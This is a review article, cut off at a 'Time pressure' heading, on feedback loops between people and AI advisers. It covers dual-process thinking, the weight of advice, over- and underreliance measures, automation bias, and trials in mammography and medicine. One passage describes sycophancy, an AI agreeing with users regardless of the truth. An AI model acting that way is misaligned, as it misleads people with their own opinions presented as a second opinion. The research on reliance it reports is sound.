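# Feedback loops between people and AI advisers, and their effects on judgement

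## Judgement, advice and feedback loops: the basic ideas

In a feedback loop between people and AI advisers, an AI's output changes a person's judgement, and the changed judgement then alters the output of that AI or a later one. The advisers are mostly chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language, and prediction systems like those banks and hospitals use. Researchers study these loops because they could gradually weaken careful judgement, even if no one would call any single answer harmful. The loops can also improve people's judgement when the advice is good.

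Suppose a manager is unsure whether to dismiss an employee who has missed three deadlines. She asks a chatbot whether dismissal would be justified but, because she is annoyed, leaves out that two of the deadlines moved at short notice. The chatbot replies that repeated missed deadlines can be reasonable grounds. This convinces her, and she dismisses him. A month later, somebody else on the team is late with a report. This time she doesn't ask whether to dismiss them, only how to word the dismissal letter, so the chatbot writes one without discussing whether to send it. The chatbot had not been altered, but its first answer changed her judgement, which changed her next question and therefore the next answer.

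The case is invented, but press reports describe similar ones. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire* (2026) is about managers who rely heavily on chatbots when they hire and fire. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how common the habit is.

### Fast and slow thinking

Whether the manager judged carefully depends on what she did between reading the answer and acting on it. Psychologists commonly describe thinking as two interacting processes, intuition and deliberation. Intuition is fast and effortless, and it is how an adult knows what half of $100 is. Deliberation is the slow, effortful weighing of reasons before settling on an answer. The two can lead to different answers, as in a standard puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? "Ten cents" comes to mind first, but then the bat alone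 would cost $1.10. The correct answer is five cents.

The psychologist Wim De Neys (2023) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that people start to deliberate when two of their intuitions conflict. In one example, a person wins a prize by drawing a red marble from either a small tray with ten marbles, one of them red, or a large tray with a hundred marbles, nine of them red. The large tray is tempting because it has more red marbles, but the small one offers a better chance, 10% against 9%. Most adults practised fractions so much at school that they compare the ratios automatically, so they are also intuitively drawn to the small tray, and the conflict between the two intuitions prompts slower thought. On an older account, deliberation monitors intuition and intervenes when the two disagree. De Neys objects that this is circular, because a person must already have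 deliberated to notice the disagreement.

De Neys suggests a simple way to write this down. Give each of the two intuitions a strength between 0 and 1. The person's uncertainty is then

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation runs for as long as U stays above some threshold. Put the threshold at 0.7. Intuitions with strengths 0.9 and 0.3 give an uncertainty of 0.4, and the person answers at once. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.9, and the person stops to think. If thinking then weakens the second intuition to 0.2, uncertainty drops to 0.5 and deliberation ends.

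This scheme doesn't guarantee a right answer. De Neys stresses that people also deliberate to find arguments for what they already believe, and the manager could spend an hour doing that with the chatbot's reply. People also don't always sense a conflict when they need to. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, give the example of an argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and so roses are flowers. People regularly accept it because the conclusion is true, though the flaw is obvious if humans replace roses. A fluent reply that fits what the manager already suspects is rather like the version with roses. De Neys's model is about people reasoning without an adviser, so applying it to AI is an inference. It suggests that a confident answer from an adviser might cut thinking short by strengthening one intuition enough to push uncertainty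 below the threshold.

### How far advice moves a person

To measure an adviser's effect on someone's judgement, a researcher has to know what the person thought beforehand. In a judge-advisor experiment, a person answers a question, receives advice, and may then revise the answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version with an AI as the adviser. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, made their own prediction again, and rated their confidence in it.

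Where the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the manager forecasts that an employee will close 40 sales next quarter. An AI forecasts 60, and she revises her forecast to 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 sales between her first forecast and the AI's, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of zero would mean that she ignored the AI, and a weight of one that she adopted its forecast. Many experimenters use this ratio, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 independent datasets of it.

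The ratio can fall outside the range from zero to one, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. A manager who moves past the advice to 65 scores 1.25, and one who moves away from it to 35 scores −0.25. The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the AI had said 41 and she had ended at 43, her weight would be 3, even though she had changed her estimate by only three sales.

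If the manager's and the AI's forecasts are equally good and their errors are independent, the midpoint will on average be closer to the truth than either forecast, so a weight of 0.5 is sensible. When the adviser is better or worse than she is, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses the rule w = r / (1 + r), where r is how precise the person takes the AI to be relative to her own first forecast. A weight of 0.75 corresponds to r = 3, so the manager behaved as though the AI were three times as precise as she was. She may have been right, but we can't tell from the weight of advice alone.

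### When following advice is a mistake

We need to know the correct answer to tell whether someone relied too much or too little on AI advice. Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, when one could have done better without it. If the employee's true figure turns out to be 42, the manager's first forecast of 40 was close, and she overrelied on the AI by letting its advice change her mind. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, and doing worse as a result. The manager would have underrelied if she had stuck to 40 when the true figure was 60.

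*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists every combination of the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer for questions with a right and a wrong answer. Some researchers use a broad count, based only on the advice and the final answer. Others use a narrower count, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which includes only cases where exactly one of the first answer and the advice was right.

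| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | appropriate |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | appropriate |
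| right | right | wrong | underreliance | left out |
| right | right | right | appropriate | left out |

The choice of count can greatly change the reported rate of overreliance. Suppose an AI gives a manager wrong advice in 20 cases. In 12 of them, her first answer is also wrong and she stays wrong. In the other 8, her first answer is right, but she switches to the AI's wrong answer in 4. The broad count gives overreliance in 16 of 20 cases, and the narrow count gives 4 of 8. The narrow count fits the definition above better, because in the 12 shared errors her first answer was no better than the advice.

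People can follow advice often without overreliance. Suppose an AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and two managers each accept its advice 70 times. One accepts 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, the result expected if she chose which advice to accept at random. The other accepts 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes a person's general readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. Greater readiness improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, even if that ability stays poor, but it can worsen them when the person is more accurate. Telling people to be warier of AI therefore does not always help.

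Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss problems it doesn't flag, without using other available evidence. It is one possible cause of overreliance. For example, a manager using software that flags employees whose output has fallen might reprimand a flagged employee even though leave records in the same folder explain the drop. She might also overlook an unflagged colleague whose customers have been complaining for weeks.

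Cognitive offloading means handing a defined part of a mental task to an outside tool while keeping charge of the whole. For example, the manager might have a chatbot put two years of deadlines into a table, then read the table and make up her own mind. Researchers contrast this with cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If the table leaves out the deadlines that moved and she never looks at the originals, she has also let the chatbot decide which evidence she considers.

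Calibration is the match between how confident or trusting someone is and how often the answer or adviser is right. If a manager is 90% sure of each of ten judgements but right about only six, her confidence is badly calibrated. Her trust in a chatbot is badly calibrated if she expects nine good answers in ten and gets six. Trust here is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis warn against inferring one from the other. An employee may distrust a system and still have to use it. To become better calibrated, people usually need ground-truth feedback, which means being told afterwards what the correct answer was. A manager gets very little of this feedback on dismissals, because she never finds out how the dismissed employee would have done if he had stayed.

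### From a single link to a closed loop

So far the influence has run one way, from the AI to the person. This link becomes part of a closed loop only if the person's changed judgement alters later AI output. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) borrow the distinction between open and closed loops from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time. Signals in an open-loop system only pass forward, whereas the output of a closed-loop system comes back as an input.

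Human judgement can feed back into a chatbot's output by several routes. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, distinguish adaptation within the current conversation, retrieval of stored information about the user, and changes to the model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training. If the manager writes that she has made up her mind, the chatbot uses that remark as part of the text from which it generates its next reply. If she has switched on a memory feature, it might carry the remark into next month's conversation. The parameters change only if a developer trains on conversations like hers, and Li and colleagues do not assume that every assistant learns from each chat. They add that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. The opening example shows this last route, which works even with a chatbot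 that has no memory.

Retraining, conversely, does not always close a loop. A weather model can take in new measurements every day, but its forecasts do not change the weather. Pagan and colleagues class such systems as open-loop with memory. The loop is closed if a hiring model is retrained only on data about the people the company hired, because the model's past recommendations helped to choose them. A closed loop does not always make things worse. A thermostat uses one to keep a room's temperature steady, and Pagan and colleagues find that loops in automated decision-making can reduce bias as well as entrench it.

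Whether an error keeps growing in a feedback loop depends on how strongly the AI and the person influence each other. Suppose that an error of one unit in the AI's output shifts the person's judgement by half a unit, and that each unit of shift in the person adds 0.4 units of error to the next output. Each round then adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 times as much error as the one before, and the total in the AI's output levels off at 1.25 units. If the product were above one, the error would keep growing without levelling off. An experiment that measures only the AI's effect on the person cannot show which of these will happen.

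Yet many studies measure a single link in the loop. Raees and Papangelis report that experiments on reliance mostly capture one-off interactions. In the neighbouring field of recommender systems, which suggest products, posts or routes, *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) found only a handful of studies that go beyond one-way influence. Following a full loop there would take records, at every turn, of what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the developers retrained it on those reactions. Companies hold most of this data and rarely publish it. Conversations are easier to follow in both directions, as *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) did with chat logs, but such work is rare.

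Six links recur in research on AI advice, and all of them could occur in the manager's case. A ready-made answer can cut her deliberation short before she has formed her own view. Her trust in the chatbot may go uncorrected because nobody tells her when its advice was wrong. She may lose the skill of assessing staff, which she would need to check the chatbot's advice. An AI that learns from slightly biased human judgements can become more biased than those judgements, and she can then learn the larger bias from it. Because of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or validate the user regardless of the truth, she may mistake her own opinion, repeated back to her, for a second opinion. Finally, her dismissals go into the personnel files, and a later system may learn from those files whom to recommend for dismissal.

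## Whether people trust machine suggestions too much

Several of those links depend on people accepting bad AI advice. People do this, but they also reject good advice, and the same person often does both in one session. In experiments where the AI is more accurate than the person, rejecting good advice tends to reduce the accuracy of people's decisions more than accepting bad advice does.

### From automation bias to algorithm appreciation

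In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in experiments. They called its two forms omission errors (missing what an automated aid doesn't flag) and commission errors (following its wrong instructions). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students on a simulated flight tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

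Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for students without it. That made them about as accurate as the aid, which was right on 88 of the 100 events. They underestimated how often it announced events, guessing 81% on average when the real figure was 94%.

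Research on forecasting then seemed to point the other way. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could bet on human forecasts or on those of a more accurate statistical model. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some began with a practice round of 15 students, in which they saw how accurate their own forecasts were, how accurate the model's were, or both. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast close to the truth. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion and attributed it to people losing confidence in a model faster than in a person after the same mistake.

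Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. They pointed out that people routinely take advice from Google Search, Netflix and spell-checkers, which would be odd if they distrusted algorithms.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, and said that people might trust one they had no experience with. The type of decision matters too. Xin Qin and colleagues pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants (summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no*, 2025). People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and did not think the decision had to be tailored to them. This is why a patient may prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI for diagnosing skin cancer. Zehnle, Hildebrand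 and Valenzuela (2025) pooled experiments with 76,142 consumers and found a mild average aversion (about a fifth of a standard deviation) that varied with context and was changing fast.

Preferences like these help determine whether someone consults an AI, but they don't reliably predict what the person does with a particular answer. The students in Skitka's study underrated their automated aid and followed it anyway.

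### When following a fallible AI is the right policy

Suppose a manager must predict whether each of 100 job applicants would stay for at least a year. An AI is right about 90 of them, and she would be right about 70 on her own. If she copies every answer, she scores 90 and makes ten mistakes that were all the AI's. Since the answer is yes or no, an override is right exactly when the AI is wrong. If she overrides the AI n times and is right k times, she gains k correct answers and loses n − k, so her score is

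90 + k − (n − k) = 90 + 2k − n

This is above 90 only if k is more than half of n, so her overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

That is harder than it sounds. If her mistakes and the AI's are independent, the 100 applicants divide up like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager right | 63 | 7 |
| Manager wrong | 27 | 3 |

She and the AI disagree about 34 applicants, and she is right about only seven of them. A disagreement raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 10% to about 21%, but the AI is still right nearly four times out of five. If she trusted herself every time, she would score 70 again. If she overrode the AI only in the seven cases where she was right, she would score 97. A more realistic aim is to override it only when she has a strong reason. If she does that eight times and is right five times, she scores 92.

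The rational-deference objection to many claims about overreliance is that a person who copies a wrong answer may be following the best policy available to her. The manager who copies everything has an overreliance rate of 100% on the narrow count described earlier, since she gives up her own right answer in all seven cases where it would have helped. But she also scores 20 points more than she would have alone. Alberdi et al. (2009) argued that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err with computer support, and so lead organisations to remedies, such as more training, that do not address every cause.

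The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If p is the probability that the AI is wrong, the more general rule is to override when

p × (cost of following a wrong answer) > (1 − p) × (cost of rejecting a right one)

If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests, a doctor should override an AI's all-clear once the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in ten.

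The objection also assumes that the manager knows how accurate the AI is on applicants like hers. A figure of 90% for office staff may not hold for drivers. The objection also hardly excuses someone who can easily check better evidence. Skitka's students had gauges that were never wrong, so following an instruction that contradicted the gauges was a mistake, even if the students were busy with the joystick.

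### Separating good reliance from bad

Total accuracy can hide how often people reject right advice or accept wrong advice, so many researchers use two separate rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the AI's advice is wrong. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 studies, ten used the first rate and nine used the second.

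For the manager, the first rate covers 27 applicants and the second covers seven. Three ways she might handle them are below, assuming she never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| Policy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 27 of 27 (100%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 90 |
| Accepts most advice | 25 of 27 (93%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 91 |
| Often resists advice | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 89 |

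The third policy is by far the best at resisting wrong advice, but it gives the lowest score. She has almost four times as many chances to gain from good advice as to be hurt by bad advice, so accepting good advice slightly less often outweighs resisting bad advice much more often. With a less accurate AI, the order could reverse. So results that show only how often people followed wrong advice can't show whether they would have been better off trusting the AI less.

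### How people handle a mixture of right and wrong advice

Two papers from November 2026 show both mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose the listings so that this advice matched the verdicts of three car experts 75% of the time. They didn't tell participants whether they or the AI had been right.

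In a study by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so just under a third of their overrides were right. To do better than the AI alone, they needed more than half to be right. They got about 64% of the prices right, but would have got 75% if they had followed the AI every time. The study tested four versions of the display, and accuracy was well below 75% with all of them, ranging from 61.8% to 66.9%.

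Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, overriding 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But the AI was right three times in four, so their overrides did more harm than good. They also accepted wrong advice in 15.3% of trials. By the broad count, they both overrelied and underrelied in the same session, which took a median of 17 minutes. Underreliance did more damage, though participants had no way of finding out how often the AI was right.

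One of the displays increased trust for a bad reason. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. When these two assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it also cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same model, but people seem to have treated them as independent opinions.

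Participants in the car study saw the advice before they answered, so nobody knows what they would have said without it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants in total. Two of these were judge-advisor experiments, which record an answer before participants see the advice. In one, 244 people made judgements about art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin cases. Each participant made 24 judgements, and the AI's advice was misleading in five of them.

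| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before misleading advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after misleading advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Relative AI reliance | 31% | 10% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 85% |

Misleading advice led the art participants to answer wrongly on about a third of the questions they would otherwise have got right. It harmed the dermatology participants less, but good advice also helped them little. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only one time in ten, which is a very low rate. The tasks differ too much for us to attribute the whole gap between the groups to expertise.

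In the art study, participants who did better on the five misleading cases tended to do worse on the 19 cases where the advice was correct (correlation −0.42). Much of their resistance to bad advice was apparently resistance to advice in general. Bad advice doesn't always do much harm, though. In a trip-planning study of 258 people that Liu also reanalysed, accuracy on the misleading cases fell only slightly, from 47.3% to 45.7%.

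### Whether people with AI do better than either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

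The average hides a split. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
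|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

One suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. People corrected many of the AI's mistakes with the birds, but with the hotel reviews, where they did barely better than chance, they overrode more right answers than wrong ones.

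When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, overreliance cannot explain why they score below it on questions with right and wrong answers. Someone who copied every answer would get exactly the AI's score. To score lower, people have to reject more of its right answers than they correct of its wrong ones. The losses in these experiments therefore came mostly from people overriding the AI when they shouldn't have. Other writers nonetheless sometimes cite the −0.23 as a sign that people rely on AI too heavily, and Vaccaro and colleagues list both overreliance and underreliance among the possible causes.

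Most of the AI systems in that meta-analysis were older prediction tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

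The second figure is less secure than the first, because it rests on the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The agents' work was checked on only small samples of papers, and results varied widely between experiments. Because only peer-reviewed studies were counted, the newest models are bound to be underrepresented. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments, on different kinds of AI, gave the same result. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though this comparison was exploratory. Combinations may also do somewhat better in experiments that tell participants the right answers afterwards, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), which reanalysed the 2024 collection.

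### Clinicians and other professionals

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested automation bias by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product but were written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may be due to the right suggestions helping.

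The largest trial of AI in the same specialty had a very different result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so screening with AI detected more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but this difference could be due to chance.

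These two results are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong, and they made it wrong in 30% of the later cases. The Swedish trial measured the overall outcome of screening, with the mistakes a real system makes. Its radiologists may well have followed some wrong suggestions, and Gommers and colleagues did not report how often, but the benefits outweighed any harm this did. Besides giving advice, the software decided how many people looked at each mammogram, a kind of division of labour associated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis. So we can't credit the whole gain to radiologists' good judgement about when to follow the advice.

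Studies of doctors using chatbots and other language models have found both too much reliance and too little. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than specialists do, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. By contrast, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement.

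Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared material for doctors' consultations. A classifier could tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot little better than chance, and their diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors were not pasting in the chatbot's conclusions, but weaker evidence about their judgement, because the comparison doesn't isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

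In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions with advice that was always appropriate. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the session went on. They never learned whether any advice was right, so bad experiences can't explain the decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. They also cite a field study of three radiology departments, where radiologists in two departments found this comparison so burdensome that they stopped using the AI's output. They summarize earlier research as showing that experts tend to rely on advice too little and novices too much. The dermatology participants fit that pattern, but Dratsch's experienced radiologists show that expertise only partly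 protects against overreliance.

### What rigged advice shows about current models

Almost all the evidence of overreliance comes from experiments in which researchers controlled how often the advice was wrong. The error rate was 12% for Skitka's aid, 25% for the car prices, 21% in the art and dermatology studies and 30% in the later part of Dratsch's study. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 studies, of which seven simulated the AI and 20 used novices. Current models have far lower error rates than those in the experiments on many ordinary questions, though not on all.

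The experiments still show how often people catch an AI's wrong answers. To estimate the harm in real use, we also need to know how often the AI is wrong. The car buyers caught 39% of the AI's mistakes, so with an AI that was wrong 25 times in 100, about 15 mistakes got through. With an AI that is wrong twice in 100, only two would get through even if nobody checked. If only the number of mistakes matters, a more accurate AI can more than make up for people checking less carefully.

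Rigged advice may also exaggerate how much accuracy people lose by deferring. When researchers invent the wrong answers, they can assign them to cases that a person would easily have got right alone. A real model probably errs more often on hard cases, where the person might have been wrong too. The car study partly avoids this problem because GPT-5.1 produced the wrong answers and the researchers chose only how many to include.

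In another respect, the experiments may understate how much people over-rely on AI. Participants get wrong advice several times in half an hour, which gives them a reason to stay alert that people who use a very accurate AI for months don't have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, and made worse judgements as a result.

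In a chess study included in Liu's reanalysis, participants kept taking an AI's advice after it suddenly became bad. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 trials. Participants in this group chose a good move 69.6% of the time before the change and 20.8% of the time in the five trials after it, which is about how often the AI was right. In the last five trials, they recovered to 32.8%. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no comparable drop, so they could still play as well as before. A current model could cause a milder version of this when a user moves from questions it handles well to ones it doesn't, without any sign that the advice has got worse.

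Few experiments test people with an AI that is wrong only once or twice in a hundred answers. A practical reason is that each participant would see very few mistakes. At an error rate of 2%, a session of 24 questions would contain about half a mistake on average. Showing each participant 12 genuine mistakes, the same as the number of invented mistakes shown to the radiologists in Dratsch's study, would take about 600 questions per person.

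## What a ready-made answer does to deliberation

The experiments described so far measure how often people accept wrong advice, but not how much they think before accepting it. That thinking matters for feedback loops because someone who has checked one answer is better able to notice when the next is wrong than someone who only copied it. Two sets of experiments from 2026 examine how a ready-made answer affects people's own judgement.

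### How an early answer can prevent doubt

In De Neys's model of deliberation, a person stops to think when two intuitions are close in strength, and an adviser can change either strength. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, suppose that "ten cents" has a strength of 0.8 for someone, and her vague feeling that this can't be right has a strength of 0.6. Her uncertainty is 0.8, above the example threshold of 0.7, so she checks her sum and probably finds the mistake. Now suppose she asks a chatbot first. It replies "ten cents" with a short, confident explanation, which raises the strength of that answer to 0.95 but leaves her doubt at 0.6. Her uncertainty is now 0.65, below the threshold, so she answers without checking.

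A chatbot can also start deliberation by contradicting her. If "ten cents" has a strength of 0.9 and her doubt has a strength of 0.2, she would normally answer without thinking. If the chatbot replies "five cents", that answer might gain a strength of 0.7, which raises her uncertainty from 0.3 to 0.8. But if she trusts the chatbot so much that "five cents" rises to 1 and "ten cents" falls to 0.4, her uncertainty is only 0.4, and she switches to the right answer without working out why it is right.

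When someone has no idea of the answer, both strengths are near zero and her uncertainty is near 1, so she will either think hard or admit that she doesn't know. If a chatbot then gives her an answer with a strength of 0.7, her uncertainty falls to 0.3, and she may do neither.

These strengths are invented, but they imply a testable prediction that people should decide faster when an AI confirms their first answer than when it contradicts it. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, people chose a diagnosis and then heard an AI voice confirm or contradict it. They took an average of 2.7 seconds to settle on a final diagnosis after confirmation and 6.0 seconds after contradiction. They changed their first diagnosis in 1.2% of trials after confirmation and 45.7% after contradiction, so some of the extra time may just have been spent picking another option.

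### Offloading, surrender and the third system

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) treats AI as a third process alongside intuition and deliberation. Psychologists often call those two System 1 and System 2, so Shaw and Nave call AI System 3 and their proposal Tri-System Theory. System 3 works outside the brain, runs automatically, depends on its training data and responds to what the user does. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says they think AI needs its own category because its answers look analytical, like the products of deliberation, but getting them takes as little effort as intuition.

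The theory includes several ways of answering a question. The examples here show how a manager might use each one to decide whether to promote someone.

| Route | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Decides at once that he is ready |
| Deliberation | Feels torn, so weighs his record before deciding |
| Cognitive offloading | Has a chatbot summarise his reviews, then weighs them herself |
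| Cognitive surrender | Has a brief hunch, asks the chatbot and adopts its verdict unchecked |
| Autopilot | Passes the question to the chatbot and uses its verdict without forming any view |
| Hybrid routes | Checks the verdict before adopting it, for example, or adopts it and finds reasons afterwards |

Offloading differs from surrender in that the manager keeps reasoning after the reply arrives. Shaw and Nave say that surrender goes further than automation bias, because a person who surrenders stops deliberating altogether and may come to believe that the AI's reasoning was her own. They don't think surrender is always irrational.

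According to the theory, AI can also prompt deliberation, as when a chatbot's answer is surprising or hard to follow. So heavy use of AI wouldn't confirm the theory's more worrying claim. To confirm it, an experiment has to show that people give up judgement they would otherwise have used.

### Seven puzzles and an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a little work. Participants typed in their own answers. Those with AI also had a ChatGPT window, running OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

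Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who worked without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on only slightly more than half of the puzzles, and these averages include the puzzles on which they didn't. When they did consult it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

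The last figure overstates how often the chatbot caused wrong answers. People working alone got more than half of the answers wrong, and the puzzles are built to draw people to the same mistake that the chatbot made. We can estimate the difference by assuming that people who didn't consult the chatbot scored 45.8%, and that those who did would have scored the same without it. The 31.5% average then implies that people who consulted a wrong chatbot got about 19% right. In 100 such cases, they lost about 27 of the 46 right answers they would have given alone. The narrow measure of overreliance excludes the 54 answers they would have got wrong anyway, which puts the rate closer to 60% than 80%. That is still high, and the estimate is rough because the people who chose to consult the chatbot may have been weaker at puzzles.

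The chatbot was right about half the time, so people who had it averaged about 51% across all the puzzles, slightly better than the 45.8% of people without it. Their confidence rose more than their scores did. At the end, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than the 65.3 of people without the chatbot. If we read these ratings as estimates of the percentage they got right, people were overconfident by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 points with it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

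People who said they trusted AI were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow its mistakes. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so a session that seemed to go well may have raised their trust. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's mistakes.

### Time pressure

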